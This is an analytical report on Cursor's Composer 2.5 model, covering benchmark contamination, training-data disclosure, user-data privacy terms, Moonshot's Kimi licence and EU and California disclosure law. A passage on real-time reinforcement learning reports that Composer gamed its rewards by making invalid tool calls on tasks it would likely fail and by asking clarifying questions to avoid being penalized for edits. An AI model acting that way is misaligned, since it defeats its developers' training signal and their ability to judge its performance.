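Cursor has good reasons for wanting its own test. The tasks in public benchmarks come from open-source projects, so a model may have seen the solutions during training. OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of such tasks, after it found that leading models could reproduce solutions from memory. Scores on SWE-bench Verified also tend to be close together. In the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, Cursor notes that Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, scored 73.3% and GPT-5 scored 74.9%, although the gap between them is wider on more varied tests.

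CursorBench tasks come from sessions in which Cursor's engineers worked with an agent. They are larger and vaguer than those in public benchmarks. The median task requires changing 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two versions of SWE-bench, and the median description is 390 characters long, compared with 1,185 to 3,055. Epoch AI adds that the tasks include finding bugs, planning, and reviewing code, and that Cursor tests each model at several levels of effort. Cursor checks whether the code works, how good it is, and how efficiently the agent worked.

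Digital Applied (2026) agrees with Cursor's criticism of public benchmarks but objects to its remedy, CursorBench. Cursor has not disclosed how many tasks the test contains or released the tasks or the software that runs them, so nobody else can repeat a result. The website BenchLM displays CursorBench scores but leaves them out of its own scoring because the test comes from the maker of one of the models. Epoch AI also displays the scores, but it copies them from Cursor's public leaderboard, so its listing is not independent confirmation.

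The number of tasks, which Cursor didn't disclose, matters when scores are close. At the rivals' default settings, Composer 2.5 led Opus 4.7 by 63.2% to 61.6%. The choice of tasks alone would give a score of 63% a standard error of about 3.4 points with 200 tasks, or about 1.1 points with 2,000. Cursor averages the results of several runs, which reduces random variation between attempts but not the error from the choice of tasks. Comparing models on identical tasks is more precise than these figures suggest, but readers still can't tell whether the 1.6-point lead is due to chance. The 25-point gap between Composer 2 and Kimi is too large to be explained by the choice of tasks, unless the test is very small.

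A larger worry is that Composer has an advantage on CursorBench because it was trained to work in the harness that Cursor uses for the test. During the reinforcement learning of Composer 2, Cursor also tracked the model's progress on CursorBench tasks, and it used the loss on its own codebase to help choose the base model. None of this amounts to training on the test, but a developer who keeps whatever raises a particular score will gradually fit the model to that test. This may be fine for Cursor's customers, since they use the same harness, but it makes CursorBench a weaker guide to how Composer compares with a rival that runs in its maker's own tool.

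Cursor could let an outside organisation run the test under a confidentiality agreement. It could also publish retired tasks, removing its private code where necessary, so that others could at least judge how well it writes and marks them.

### The codebase in Grok 4.5's training data

In his talk to developers, Robinson said that CursorBench draws mostly on Cursor's own codebase, "which is held out from training". That safeguard failed for Grok 4.5, which Cursor and SpaceXAI released in July 2026. Cursor disclosed in a footnote to *Introducing Grok 4.5* that an earlier snapshot of its codebase had accidentally been included in the training data. It said this gave Grok 4.5 an advantage on CursorBench, though the exact effect was unclear.

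A model can benefit from such a snapshot without seeing the test questions. It may have memorized where a function is and how the parts of the program fit together, which other models have to work out by searching. If the snapshot was taken after an engineer fixed a particular bug, it may even contain the solution.

Cursor left CursorBench out of the launch post's results, said it had removed the data for future models and announced a larger update to the test. The reactions were mild. *SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 Undercuts Anthropic and OpenAI on Coding Agent Pricing* called the disclosure a small transparency note worth flagging. Handy AI described the test as "conspicuously missing" and gave Cursor's explanation. razomua.media's *Grok 4.5 Released with Acknowledged Benchmark Contamination* was more suspicious, suggesting that Cursor withdrew its own benchmark both out of honesty and because the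 results were unwelcome.

The suspicion is hard to reconcile with the direction of the error, since contamination would have raised Grok 4.5's score and Cursor gave up the chance to advertise that score. Cursor also reported the fault before anyone else did, though outsiders had almost no means of finding it because both the test and the training data were private. In March, by contrast, it had named Kimi only after somebody else found the evidence.

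Because of the disclosure, readers knew to disregard Grok 4.5's results on CursorBench. Cursor also made the promised update, later reporting a score of 48.6% for Grok 4.7 on CursorBench 4.1. But its product page for Grok 4.5 still listed CursorBench among the model's results.

Cursor did not say in the footnote whether it had checked Composer 2.5 for the same fault. Nothing indicates that the snapshot was in that model's data, and Cursor had said in the Composer 2 report that its choice of tasks completely avoided contamination. That assurance is less convincing after July, because Cursor had given a similar one about its codebase shortly before the Grok 4.5 disclosure. Cursor could test for an effect by comparing each model's results on tasks from before and after the snapshot. A model that had learned from the snapshot should do unusually well on the older tasks.

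## What is known about the training data

Outsiders know only from Cursor's own disclosure that its codebase got into Grok 4.5's training data. They have no list of the data used to train Composer 2.5. Composer 2.5 learned from the data Moonshot had used for Kimi K2.5, the code Cursor added in continued pretraining, and the tasks Cursor set in reinforcement learning. It may also have learned from the people who use Cursor's editor.

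### What Moonshot put into Kimi K2.5

Moonshot published the amount and kinds of data it used, but not where the data came from. According to *Kimi K2.5*, Moonshot first trained the model's image-processing component on about 1 trillion tokens of captions and other text paired with images and video. The main stage used about 15 trillion tokens of text, images, video and screenshots, with more weight on code than in Kimi K2's training. A final stage of about 700 billion tokens added long documents, long videos and long chains of reasoning. Moonshot also limited how often it trained the model on material from any one source, so it must have kept some record of its sources, which it did not publish.

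For the fine-tuning that followed, Moonshot generated answers with Kimi K2, the reasoning model K2 Thinking, and "proprietary in-house expert models". It also used human annotation and several rounds of checking. Readers can't tell what the expert models were trained on. NVIDIA's developer documentation for Kimi K2.5 lists the labelling of the training data as "Undisclosed".

Cursor inherited the results of all this when it downloaded the parameters. It probably knows little more about the sources than anyone else who has read Moonshot's report.

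### Anthropic's accusation against Moonshot

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused Moonshot and two other Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek and MiniMax, of copying Claude's abilities through distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes over 3.4 million exchanges with Claude to Moonshot, made through hundreds of fraudulent accounts. The requests focused on agents' reasoning and tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use and vision. Anthropic wrote that Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces, the steps a model writes out before its answer.

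Anthropic said it had identified Moonshot because data attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The claim is specific, and Anthropic would risk a lot by inventing it. But Anthropic published no logs, so outsiders can't check the claim. It also had reasons to make the accusation, since it competes with Moonshot and used the same post to argue for export controls on chips.

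The link to Kimi K2.5 is weaker. Anthropic gave no dates for Moonshot's activity and named no model that had benefited from it. Moonshot released K2.5 on 27 January, the date of Willison's post *Kimi K2.5* and four weeks before Anthropic's statement, so the timing makes a connection possible. Moonshot also advertised K2.5 as having the skills Anthropic listed.

Any such outputs would have mattered mostly in fine-tuning, where a model learns from a much smaller set of selected examples than in its main training stage. If each exchange yielded 5,000 tokens, the total would be 17 billion, which is a lot for fine-tuning but about 0.1% of the tokens in K2.5's main training stage. If Moonshot used them for fine-tuning, its description of the fine-tuning data is incomplete, unless Claude's outputs reached K2.5 indirectly through one of the unnamed expert models.

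Anthropic's post contains no reply from Moonshot. China's Ministry of Commerce answered a similar charge that summer about a later model, Kimi K3. On 22 July, Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, wrote that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop that model, in a post that the Japanese news site PC Watch reproduced. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, provides the ministry's answer in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* and notes that the ministry flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models while arguing that distillation was widespread in both countries.

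Anthropic called distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method", but it objected to a competitor distilling Claude through false accounts. Fortune (2026) reported the charge as a violation of "corporate law", but Anthropic had alleged a breach of its terms of service and regional restrictions.

Cursor didn't mention the dispute when it launched Composer 2, 24 days after the accusation, or when it launched Composer 2.5. There are fair reasons for leaving it out. The accusation was already public, unproven and not specifically about K2.5, and Cursor couldn't settle it. Repeating every accusation against a supplier would also fill launch posts with disputes between other parties.

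Anthropic's dispute with Moonshot was unusually relevant to Cursor's product. Anthropic had accused Moonshot, which made Cursor's base model, of copying coding and tool-use skills, which are what Cursor sells. Cursor also resells Claude. A customer's lawyers would reasonably want to know whether Cursor had asked Moonshot for any assurance about the accusation, and Cursor could have told them in one or two sentences of a system card.

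A developer should at least name the base model so that readers can look up such disputes. Customers of Composer 2 could not do this at its launch. The accusation may have given Cursor another reason to leave out Kimi's name in March, but nothing published shows that it did.

### The code Cursor added

Cursor's only description of its data for continued pretraining is a phrase in the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, which says Cursor trained Kimi K2.5 further on "a large code-dominated data mix". The report does not give the data's sources, licences or token count, or say what the mix contained besides code. The launch post for Composer 2.5 adds no details about the data. The licences matter because many open-source developers set conditions on the reuse of their code, such as giving credit, and people disagree about whether those conditions apply to training.

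For Cursor's customers, the main question is whether the mix included private code. In continued pretraining, a model learns to predict the text itself and may later reproduce parts of it, such as a password someone left in a file. Cursor's terms let it train on the codebases of users who have turned off Privacy Mode. It has not said whether any of that code went into the mix.

Apart from the entry in *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* that marked the data as undisclosed, reviewers paid little attention to this.

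### Synthetic tasks without a number or an author

Cursor claimed "25x more synthetic tasks" but gave no starting figure, so the total could be 25,000 or a million. Cursor never trained Composer 2 on the same task twice. If it did the same with Composer 2.5, knowing the total would also reveal how many different synthetic problems the model practised on.

The Batch also noted that Cursor had not named the model that generated the tasks. In its feature deletion example, Cursor refers to the model that removes the code only as "the agent".

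A generator's mistakes can reach the trained model through the reward. Suppose a generator writes a task that asks for all orders up to and including 31 March, but also writes a test that expects the list to stop at 30 March. A correct program fails and an incorrect one passes, so training makes the model more likely to write the incorrect one. Feature deletion reduces this risk because the codebase already has tests. But the generator still chooses what to delete, so the model gets more practice on the kinds of code the generator can handle.

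Which model generated the tasks also matters because AI companies commonly forbid customers from using their models' outputs to develop competing models. In its February post, Anthropic listed generating "tens of thousands of unique tasks" for reinforcement learning as one possible aim of illicit distillation. If Cursor had used Claude to write tasks without permission, that would have been similar to what Anthropic accused Moonshot of doing. Nothing suggests that it did, and a customer of Cursor's size might have negotiated permission.

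Cursor's *Bootstrapping Composer with autoinstall*, by Jain, Warner and Zhai, explains that Composer 1.5 set up the environments in which Composer 2 trained. The setup matters because a model whose project won't run spends its attempt repairing the installation.

The process uses two agents. The first explores a project, proposes ten commands, and describes the output each should give if the project works. The second gets three of those commands and has to install whatever they need. It may also invent missing parts, such as placeholder images or fake database tables. If the output doesn't match the description, the second agent tries again up to five times, and Cursor discards the environment if every retry fails.

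Jain and colleagues illustrate this with Celo, a large blockchain project and one of the few codebases Cursor has named in connection with its training methods. They present the example as an experiment and don't say that Composer trained on Celo.

Jain and colleagues wrote that Cursor was already using an earlier Composer for preparatory work, so an earlier Composer likely wrote the synthetic tasks. However, their post predates Composer 2.5, and they listed managing training runs, preprocessing data and tuning the architecture as other work they expected Composer to take on, but not writing tasks.

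### Training on what users do next

Cursor has written most openly about its users' data. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a post Cursor published on 26 March 2026, a week after launching Composer 2, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a system that uses people's reactions to the model as rewards. They argue that a developer can build a good copy of a programmer's computer, but that simulating the programmer is much harder.

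In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from sessions with the current checkpoint and converts users' responses into rewards. It then updates all the model's parameters and runs its tests, including CursorBench. If it finds no significant decline, it releases the new checkpoint. Cursor keeps the cycle to about five hours so that the data come from the version of the model it is updating, or nearly that version.

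Cursor had already done this with Tab, its code-completion model. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that Tab handled over 400 million requests a day, which gave Cursor a record of which suggestions people accepted.

For Composer, Cursor published results only for version 1.5. In a comparison between groups of users, the model's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. Cursor didn't say how many users took part or how uncertain the figures were. The gains look modest, but Cursor may not need large ones because it can repeat the process several times a day.

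The model also learned to exploit these rewards. At first, Cursor discarded any example in which the model made an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example was never penalized. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Later, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit looked risky, since Cursor could not penalize code that the model had not written. Cursor noticed that the model was editing less and changed the reward.

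This kind of training exposes private code less directly than continued pretraining does. The model learns mainly from its own messages and edits, with the user's files as context. But an edit often repeats parts of the file it changes, so some risk of exposure remains.

### What users agreed to

Jackson and colleagues don't say whose sessions Cursor uses. Users have to read the company's privacy terms to find out, and Cursor has changed those terms several times since May.

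ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, reproduces a clause from Cursor's privacy policy of 5 May 2026 in *AI Training Opt-Out for Inputs and Suggestions*. Cursor promised not to train on users' inputs or the model's suggestions, with three exceptions. It could analyse material flagged for a security review to improve how it enforces its terms, use material that a user had reported, for example as feedback, and use material that the user had "explicitly agreed" to let it train on.

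Cursor's separate page on data use seemed more permissive. ConductAtlas' *Privacy Mode Off* records that, a week before Composer 2.5 launched, Cursor reserved the right to train on users' code, prompts and editor actions when they had Privacy Mode off. The two documents are consistent only if turning Privacy Mode off counts as explicit agreement.

Users can give that agreement without meaning to. New users choose whether to turn Privacy Mode on when they create an account, and Martisiute (2026) admits in *Cursor AI Privacy Settings Guide* to having allowed training by accident. Cursor has said that over half its users have the setting on, according to a passage from its security page quoted in the forum thread *Grok-Code-Fast-1 Data Retention/Training Policy (Free Period)*. Hundreds of thousands of people could still have it off.

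The wording of the data-use page changed three times after the launch:

| Version | Privacy Mode on | Privacy Mode off |
|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | Neither Cursor nor any third party will train on the user's code | Cursor may train on code, prompts and editor actions |
| 9 June | Cursor will not train on "Customer Data". Providers will not store or train on it, but they may keep data for investigation if it triggers an abuse detector | Same permission to train |
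| 15 July | Same promise, with SpaceXAI's documentation added to the retention policies users should read | Same permission to train. Cursor no longer names its inference providers or mentions sharing prompts with the makers of models a user selects |
| 3 September | Same promise, with Meta's documentation added | Same permission to train |

The May and June wording comes from ConductAtlas' *Cursor Data Use & Privacy Overview* (2026) and Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*. The later changes come from ConductAtlas (2026) and its September record. The September version was still in place when ConductAtlas last captured the page, on 21 October.

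Cursor therefore had the same permission to train with Privacy Mode off throughout. Its June promise to users with Privacy Mode on is harder to compare with the earlier one. "Customer Data" is probably broader than "code", since it should also cover prompts. But Cursor replaced an unqualified promise that covered everyone with separate promises about itself and its providers, and the promise about providers had an exception for storage.

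In July, Cursor also deleted a footnote exempting accounts created before 15 October 2025 from data sharing with model providers. It may have done so only because it had just removed the sentence about such sharing, but users with those accounts could no longer point to the exemption on the page.

These terms are not unusual. Anthropic may also use coding sessions from consumer accounts to improve Claude if the user allows it, and then keeps the data for five years. Zed, which makes a rival editor, has a stricter policy and says it discards prompts and code after generating a response.

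Users and privacy writers asked about this more persistently than anyone asked about the pretraining data. In June, Penn (2026) compared Cursor's terms with xAI's in *Warning*, found Cursor's much stronger for non-enterprise customers, and advised them to have private data deleted before SpaceX completed its purchase. In August, a user on Cursor's forum asked how the terms applied to Grok Bot, another product in the group, and was told that Privacy Mode also prevented xAI from training on the data (*Privacy and Term of Use of Grok Bot with Cursor account*).

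That left open what would happen to data from people with Privacy Mode off. In its launch post for Composer 2.5, Cursor had written that the larger model it was building with SpaceXAI would benefit from "our combined data and training techniques". Cursor did not say whether that data included users' sessions. At the time, SpaceXAI was a separate company, and Cursor's privacy policy ruled out training by third parties without the user's explicit agreement.

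### Which Composer 2.5 did Cursor describe?

Nobody outside Cursor knows whether it has used real-time reinforcement learning on Composer 2.5. Cursor's product page still lists the March post among its announcements about Composer and describes the practice in the present tense. It would be odd for a company to build such a system and then stop using it. But the launch post for Composer 2.5 doesn't mention the practice, and Cursor has reported no results for that version.

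The March post also refers to checkpoints that Cursor ships "behind Auto", the setting in which its software chooses the model. Users who select Composer 2.5 by name might therefore get a fixed version while Auto users get newer ones.

Cursor could have released over 900 versions between the launch and early December if it had released a checkpoint every five hours, the fastest pace it gave. Even weekly updates would have produced more than 25.

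If the model has been changing, the launch post describes only its first version. The post would still be correct about the base model, Kimi K2.5, and the original training. But Cursor's share of the compute would have risen, if only slightly, and the data would include user sessions from after the post was published. Old benchmark scores would no longer measure the current model exactly, and the product page gives no date or checkpoint for the scores it lists. Cursor could clear up most of this by numbering its checkpoints and saying on the product page whether it is still training the model on users' sessions.

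### Reasons for saying so little

Cursor hasn't explained why it withholds details of its data, but companies usually do so because they worry about competitors, security and lawsuits. Other developers face the same concerns, and some still publish more. For example, the Korean company SK Telecom describes the data for its large model in its *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026).

| Detail | Moonshot, for Kimi K2.5 | SK Telecom, for A.X K2 | Cursor, for Composer 2 and 2.5 |
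|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining tokens | About 15 trillion, after 15 trillion for Kimi K2 | About 8.2 trillion | Not stated |
| Kinds of data | Listed for each stage | Web text, code, science and mathematics, reasoning, books, synthetic data | "Code-dominated" |
| Makers of synthetic data | Kimi K2, K2 Thinking and unnamed in-house models, for fine-tuning | In-house models and "stronger open-source models" | Not stated |

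The comparison with Moonshot weakens the argument that competition prevents Cursor from disclosing more. Moonshot also sells models, and it evidently thought it could publish a token count and a list of data types without hurting its business. An exact recipe would be more valuable to a rival, because finding the right proportions takes expensive experiments. But Cursor has written in the most detail about users' sessions, which are the data competitors would find hardest to copy.

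Security is a good reason to withhold a list of repositories, because somebody who knew which projects Cursor drew on could plant harmful code in them before the next training run. That reason doesn't cover the token count or whether an earlier Composer wrote the synthetic tasks, since neither would help an attacker.

Fear of lawsuits probably explains more of the silence. Copyright holders have sued several AI developers over training data, and a published list of sources would make such suits easier to bring. A company can disclose broad categories, as SK Telecom did, without taking much of this risk, since "books" and "code" identify no particular author. Some laws now require a summary of roughly this kind. Cursor could also say, without naming any repositories, whether it used customers' private code in continued pretraining.

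## What the Kimi licence and the law required Cursor to disclose

Cursor could owe information about Composer 2.5 to Moonshot, to the public and regulators, and to its own customers. A licence can require a company to credit the maker of a model it uses, legislation can require it to document how it trained its models, and the general law on misleading sales practices protects customers. A company can meet one of these duties and break another. MindStudio, which sells software for building AI agents, said of Composer 2 that Cursor had not disclosed the base model but had not necessarily violated the licence.

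### The clause in Moonshot's licence

Moonshot publishes Kimi K2.5 under a modified version of the MIT licence, which is common in open-source software. The ordinary MIT licence lets anyone use, change and sell the software without paying for it, as long as copies carry the copyright notice. Composer's customers never receive a copy of the parameters, so that condition matters little to them.

Moonshot AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025) requires a company that uses the software or a derivative work in a commercial product to "prominently display" the name "Kimi K2" on the product's user interface once the product has more than 100 million monthly active users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. That text accompanied an earlier Kimi model. In the thread *Share your experience with Composer 2!* on Cursor's forum, a user quoted the K2.5 version, which requires the name "Kimi K2.5",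 and asked why Cursor had not included it.

The clause applies to Composer 2.5 if three conditions hold:

1. Composer 2.5 is a derivative work of Kimi K2.5. In the everyday sense it clearly is, because Cursor started from Moonshot's parameters. The legal sense is less certain, since lawyers disagree about whether copyright protects numbers that a training program has set. But when Robinson answered critics in March, he wrote that Cursor was following the licence, not that it didn't need one.
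2. Cursor uses the model in a commercial product. It does, and the model is the default choice in its editor.
3. The product passes one of the two thresholds.

In February 2026, Cursor was taking in about $167 million a month, more than eight times the revenue threshold. This figure is its annualized revenue of $2 billion divided by twelve, since annualized revenue is normally a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Cursor probably crossed the threshold in the first half of 2025. The AI Corner's *SpaceX just offered $60 billion for Cursor* puts its annualized revenue at $100 million in January of that year and $500 million in June, or about $8 million and $42 million a month.

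The same newsletter reports over 7 million free users a month and over 1 million paying developers, well below the threshold of 100 million. That doesn't exempt Cursor, because passing either threshold triggers the licence's requirement.

Cursor might argue that the relevant product is Composer alone, not the whole editor. It hasn't published Composer's revenue, but that revenue would have to be less than 12% of the February total to stay under $20 million a month. The argument is strained in any case, because Cursor sells subscriptions to its tools and Composer 2.5 is available only through them.

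### Whether the interface showed Kimi's name

Cursor named Kimi in some places and left it out of others:

| Place | What it gave as the model's origin |
|---|---|
| Launch post, May 2026 | Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 |
| Announcement on Cursor's forum, at launch | Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, with Cursor's own continued pretraining |
| Model picker in the editor, at launch | No base. Handy AI gives the entry as "cursor-composer-2-5" |
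| Documentation page, August 2026 | "Cursor's own agentic model", with Cursor as the provider |
| Product page, December 2026 | Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, in the main text and again in the FAQ |

Cursor's forum announcement, *Composer 2.5 is now live!*, was at least aimed at people who already used the product, but a forum, a blog and a sales page are not part of a code editor's user interface. The model picker is part of that interface, and Handy AI's description of it doesn't mention Kimi. Cursor's documentation page, *Composer 2.5*, where a user would look for details of a model in the picker, doesn't mention Kimi either.

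The evidence therefore suggests, but does not prove, that Cursor did not display the name where the clause would require it. On launch day, Digital Applied's *Kimi K2.5* described the matter as publicly unconfirmed and mentioned settings and "about" pages as other places where the name might appear. However, a name that users have to search for in the settings would hardly count as prominent.

### What the partnership could change

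If Cursor had only the public licence, it probably broke the clause. But it may have had other permission, since Moonshot described Cursor's access through Fireworks AI as part of an authorized partnership.

The owner of a work can publish it under one licence and privately sell it on other terms. Software companies often offer a program for free under certain conditions and charge businesses that dislike those conditions for a version without them. Moonshot could have agreed with Fireworks that Fireworks' customers need not display Kimi's name. Cursor would then be using the model under that agreement, and the public licence's display requirement would not apply to Cursor.

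Moonshot's wording supports this reading. Moonshot describes a partnership, and using a model under a public licence doesn't require one, so it has presumably signed a further agreement.

According to Digital Applied, however, Robinson wrote that Cursor was "following the license through our inference partner terms". Taken literally, this means that the licence still applied and that Cursor complied with it through its contract with Fireworks. It is hard to see how that would work for this clause, because Fireworks runs the computers, while Cursor controls what appears on the user's screen. Digital Applied called the arrangement plausible but unusual. Fireworks also could not have waived the clause by itself. The MIT terms allow a company to sublicense the software only under the licence's conditions, so permission to leave out the name would have to come from Moonshot.

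Nobody has published the contract, so outsiders can't choose between these readings with confidence. A breach still looks unlikely. Moonshot, which the clause protects, knew by March that Cursor's product was built on Kimi and publicly called Cursor's access authorized. It probably wouldn't have done that if Cursor had been withholding a credit it owed. Moonshot's statement was about Composer 2, but Composer 2.5 uses the same checkpoint, and nothing indicates that the arrangement had ended by May.

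If the private terms replaced the clause, Cursor owed Moonshot, at the launch of Composer 2.5, only whatever public credit those terms required. If they didn't, the sentence in the launch post did not satisfy the clause, because it was in the wrong place.

Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, reports that Moonshot's later licence for Kimi K3, released in July, requires a company with a "Model as a Service" business to sign a separate agreement before any commercial use if its revenue passes $20 million over twelve months. The limit is a twelfth of the old revenue threshold, and it counts the revenue of affiliated companies. These terms don't apply to K2.5. But the kind of confusion that followed Composer 2 would be less likely with K3, because large hosts would need a contract before using it commercially.

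### When EU law treats a modifier as a provider

Even if Moonshot waived its licence clause, Cursor would still have to follow the law. The European Union's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, normally the company that develops the model and puts it on the market under its own name. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, before Composer 2.5 came out, so the model doesn't get the extra time the Act allows for older models. The Commission's power to fine providers began on 2 August 2026, about eleven weeks after the launch.

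The European Commission (2025) issued guidelines on these duties in July 2025. According to its summary, the criterion for a general-purpose model is that it was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and can generate language or turn text into images or video.

Cursor could argue, though only weakly, that a coding model like Composer 2.5 is too specialised to be general-purpose. The guidelines exempt models that can perform only a narrow task, such as transcribing speech. Composer 2.5 plans work, explains code in ordinary language, searches the web and operates a browser, and it started from a general model.

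*General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law firm CMS, explains that a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Because this is hard to measure, the Commission added a test based on compute, under which the company counts as a provider if the modification used more than a third as much compute as went into the original model.

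Sources differ slightly on how firm the compute test is. CMS calls it an indicative rule of thumb, while the European Commission's *General FAQ* presents it as the specific circumstance in which a modifier becomes a provider. The law firm Freshfields writes that a significant change "is assumed" above the threshold. The difference would matter to a company that had used a lot of compute and barely changed the model, but it matters little for Composer 2.5 because Cursor advertises large gains in capability.

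### The tests applied to Composer 2.5

The FLOP figures below come from the earlier estimate of the model's training compute, which relies on Moonshot's token counts and Cursor's 85% figure. The results are calculated from those figures and are not an authority's findings.

| Question | Threshold | Estimate for Composer 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Is it a general-purpose model? | More than 10²³ FLOP in total | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
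| Did Cursor become a provider? | More than a third of the base's compute, or 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 3.3 × 10²⁵ from Cursor |
| Does the law presume systemic risk? | More than 10²⁵ FLOP in total | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |

The answer to the question about the provider doesn't depend on the FLOP estimates. Suppose that the modifier's share of the total compute is *m*, so that the base's share is 1 − *m*. The modifier passes the test if

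*m* > (1 − *m*) / 3

which is the same as *m* > 25%. Cursor claims 85%. It would pass even if the true figure were 30%, and Composer 2 passed too, on Robinson's figure of about three quarters.

The Commission's FAQ says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, and most companies that adapt an open-weight model for their own use will stay well below the one-third threshold. Cursor is an exception by its own account. If it uses the 85% figure to show customers that the model is its own, it can't easily tell a regulator that it only adjusted Moonshot's model.

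The guidelines also set a fallback threshold for a modifier that doesn't know the original model's compute and can't estimate it. According to Freshfields, this threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the original model carries systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ FLOP if it doesn't. Cursor's estimated 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP is about ten times the higher threshold and a thousand times the lower one. Cursor probably doesn't need the fallback, since it must have estimated the compute behind Kimi to draw its chart.

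### What a provider has to document

Under the AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model has to:

- keep technical documentation on the model's training and testing, and give it to regulators on request
- give companies that build the model into their own products the information they need to use it properly
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training.

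Providers outside the EU normally also need a representative in the EU. Some of these duties do not apply to open-source models, but Cursor can't use that exemption for Composer because it does not publish the model's parameters.

A company that modifies a model has these duties only for its modification. Cursor would have to document its continued pretraining and reinforcement learning and summarize the data it used for them, but it would not have to reconstruct Moonshot's earlier work.

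Only the summary is meant for the general public. The Commission's template for it, also from July 2025, lets a provider protect trade secrets by describing much of its data in broad categories. A completed template would still answer several questions that Cursor left open at the launch. It has entries for data from users' interactions with the provider's services, for synthetic data and the models that generated it, and for the original model if the provider has modified someone else's.

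That last entry is relevant to the dispute in March. If Cursor was already the provider of Composer 2 and offered it in the EU, it should have had a public summary at launch that named Kimi K2.5. Most of the argument then was about the licence and good manners, but EU law may have been the stronger legal reason to name the base model.

Cursor's launch post, product page, documentation page and forum announcement for Composer 2.5 contain no such summary. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* is no substitute, because it gives almost no information about where the data came from. Cursor could have published a summary elsewhere on its website, so its absence from these pages doesn't prove that Cursor never published one.

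### The presumption of systemic risk

The heaviest duties apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk. Paul, Weiss, another law firm, explains that a model falls into this category under the Act if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because capabilities are hard to compare, the Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

On the estimates above, Kimi K2.5 was below this threshold at 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and Cursor's training raised it above. Cursor's training alone used about 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the total exceeds the threshold whether or not a modifier must also count the original developer's compute, a point lawyers could dispute. The Act's definition of training compute also includes compute used to generate synthetic data, which Cursor may have left out of its chart.

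This result is less certain than the one about the provider because it depends on the absolute amount of compute. If Cursor's share was 85%, the total is below 10²⁵ FLOP only if the base took less than 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a quarter of the estimate. If the estimate for the base is right, the total is below 10²⁵ FLOP only if Cursor's share was under 42%. Either error is possible, but it would have to be large.

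Composer 2 probably also exceeded the threshold. If the base model accounted for a quarter of its compute, the total was about 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If Robinson counted only the K2.5 stage as the base, the total was still about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, including the compute for Kimi K2.

A provider above the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks. It must also evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce any systemic risks it finds. It has to report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The system card that Handy AI said was missing would cover much the same subjects. But the Act does not require the provider to publish all this work, so Cursor could have notified the Commission and tested the model without outsiders knowing.

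Cursor could also try to rebut the presumption by arguing that Composer 2.5 trails the best models and that its abilities are concentrated in one field. The argument has some merit, since the model came behind Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in independent coding tests. But Cursor's marketing would make it harder to argue, because the company rates the model's intelligence as "Frontier" in its documentation and repeats the word several times on its product page. Coding is also not obviously a low-risk speciality, because the skills needed to repair software overlap with those needed to break into it.

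### California's law on training data

Composer 2.5 also falls under Assembly Bill 2013, a law in Cursor's home state of California that applies regardless of how much compute was used to train a model. The law took effect on 1 January 2026. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) quotes it as applying to developers of a generative AI system or service that is "publicly available to Californians for use". These developers must post documentation about their training data on their websites, including a high-level summary covering twelve listed topics.

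The topics include the sources or owners of the datasets, the approximate number of data points, whether the data contain copyrighted material or personal information, and whether the developer used synthetic data. The law has no minimum for users, revenue or compute. A company that substantially modifies a system counts as a developer, and retraining counts as a modification if it materially changes how the system performs. The law exempts a few systems, such as those used only for security, but not a code editor sold to the public.

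On this wording, Cursor almost certainly had to post documentation before it released Composer 2.5, but how much the documentation had to cover is less clear. The duty applies to "the data used by the developer to train" the system, which suggests that Cursor need only describe its own data and could comply without mentioning Kimi. But the summary is supposed to cover the datasets "used in the development" of the system, which could include Moonshot's. If it does, Cursor would have to describe data it had never seen, and the practical way to do so would be to name Kimi and refer readers to Moonshot's report.

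In either case Cursor would have to say more about its own contribution than it did in May. The phrase "a large code-dominated data mix" does not cover the twelve required topics. Cursor's pages about Composer 2.5 contain no documentation of the kind California requires. The law lets a developer choose where on its website to put the documentation, so here too it could be on a page that Cursor's announcements don't mention.

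### The lawsuit against the California law

SpaceXAI, then called xAI, sued in late 2025 to stop California from enforcing the law. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that the company relied on the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments to the US Constitution. Broadly, the company objects to the government forcing it to speak and to losing what it regards as trade secrets.

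In early March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. He found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, but Loring (2026) stresses that he did not declare the law constitutional. The law therefore remained in force during xAI's appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and was still in force when Cursor launched Composer 2.5 in May.

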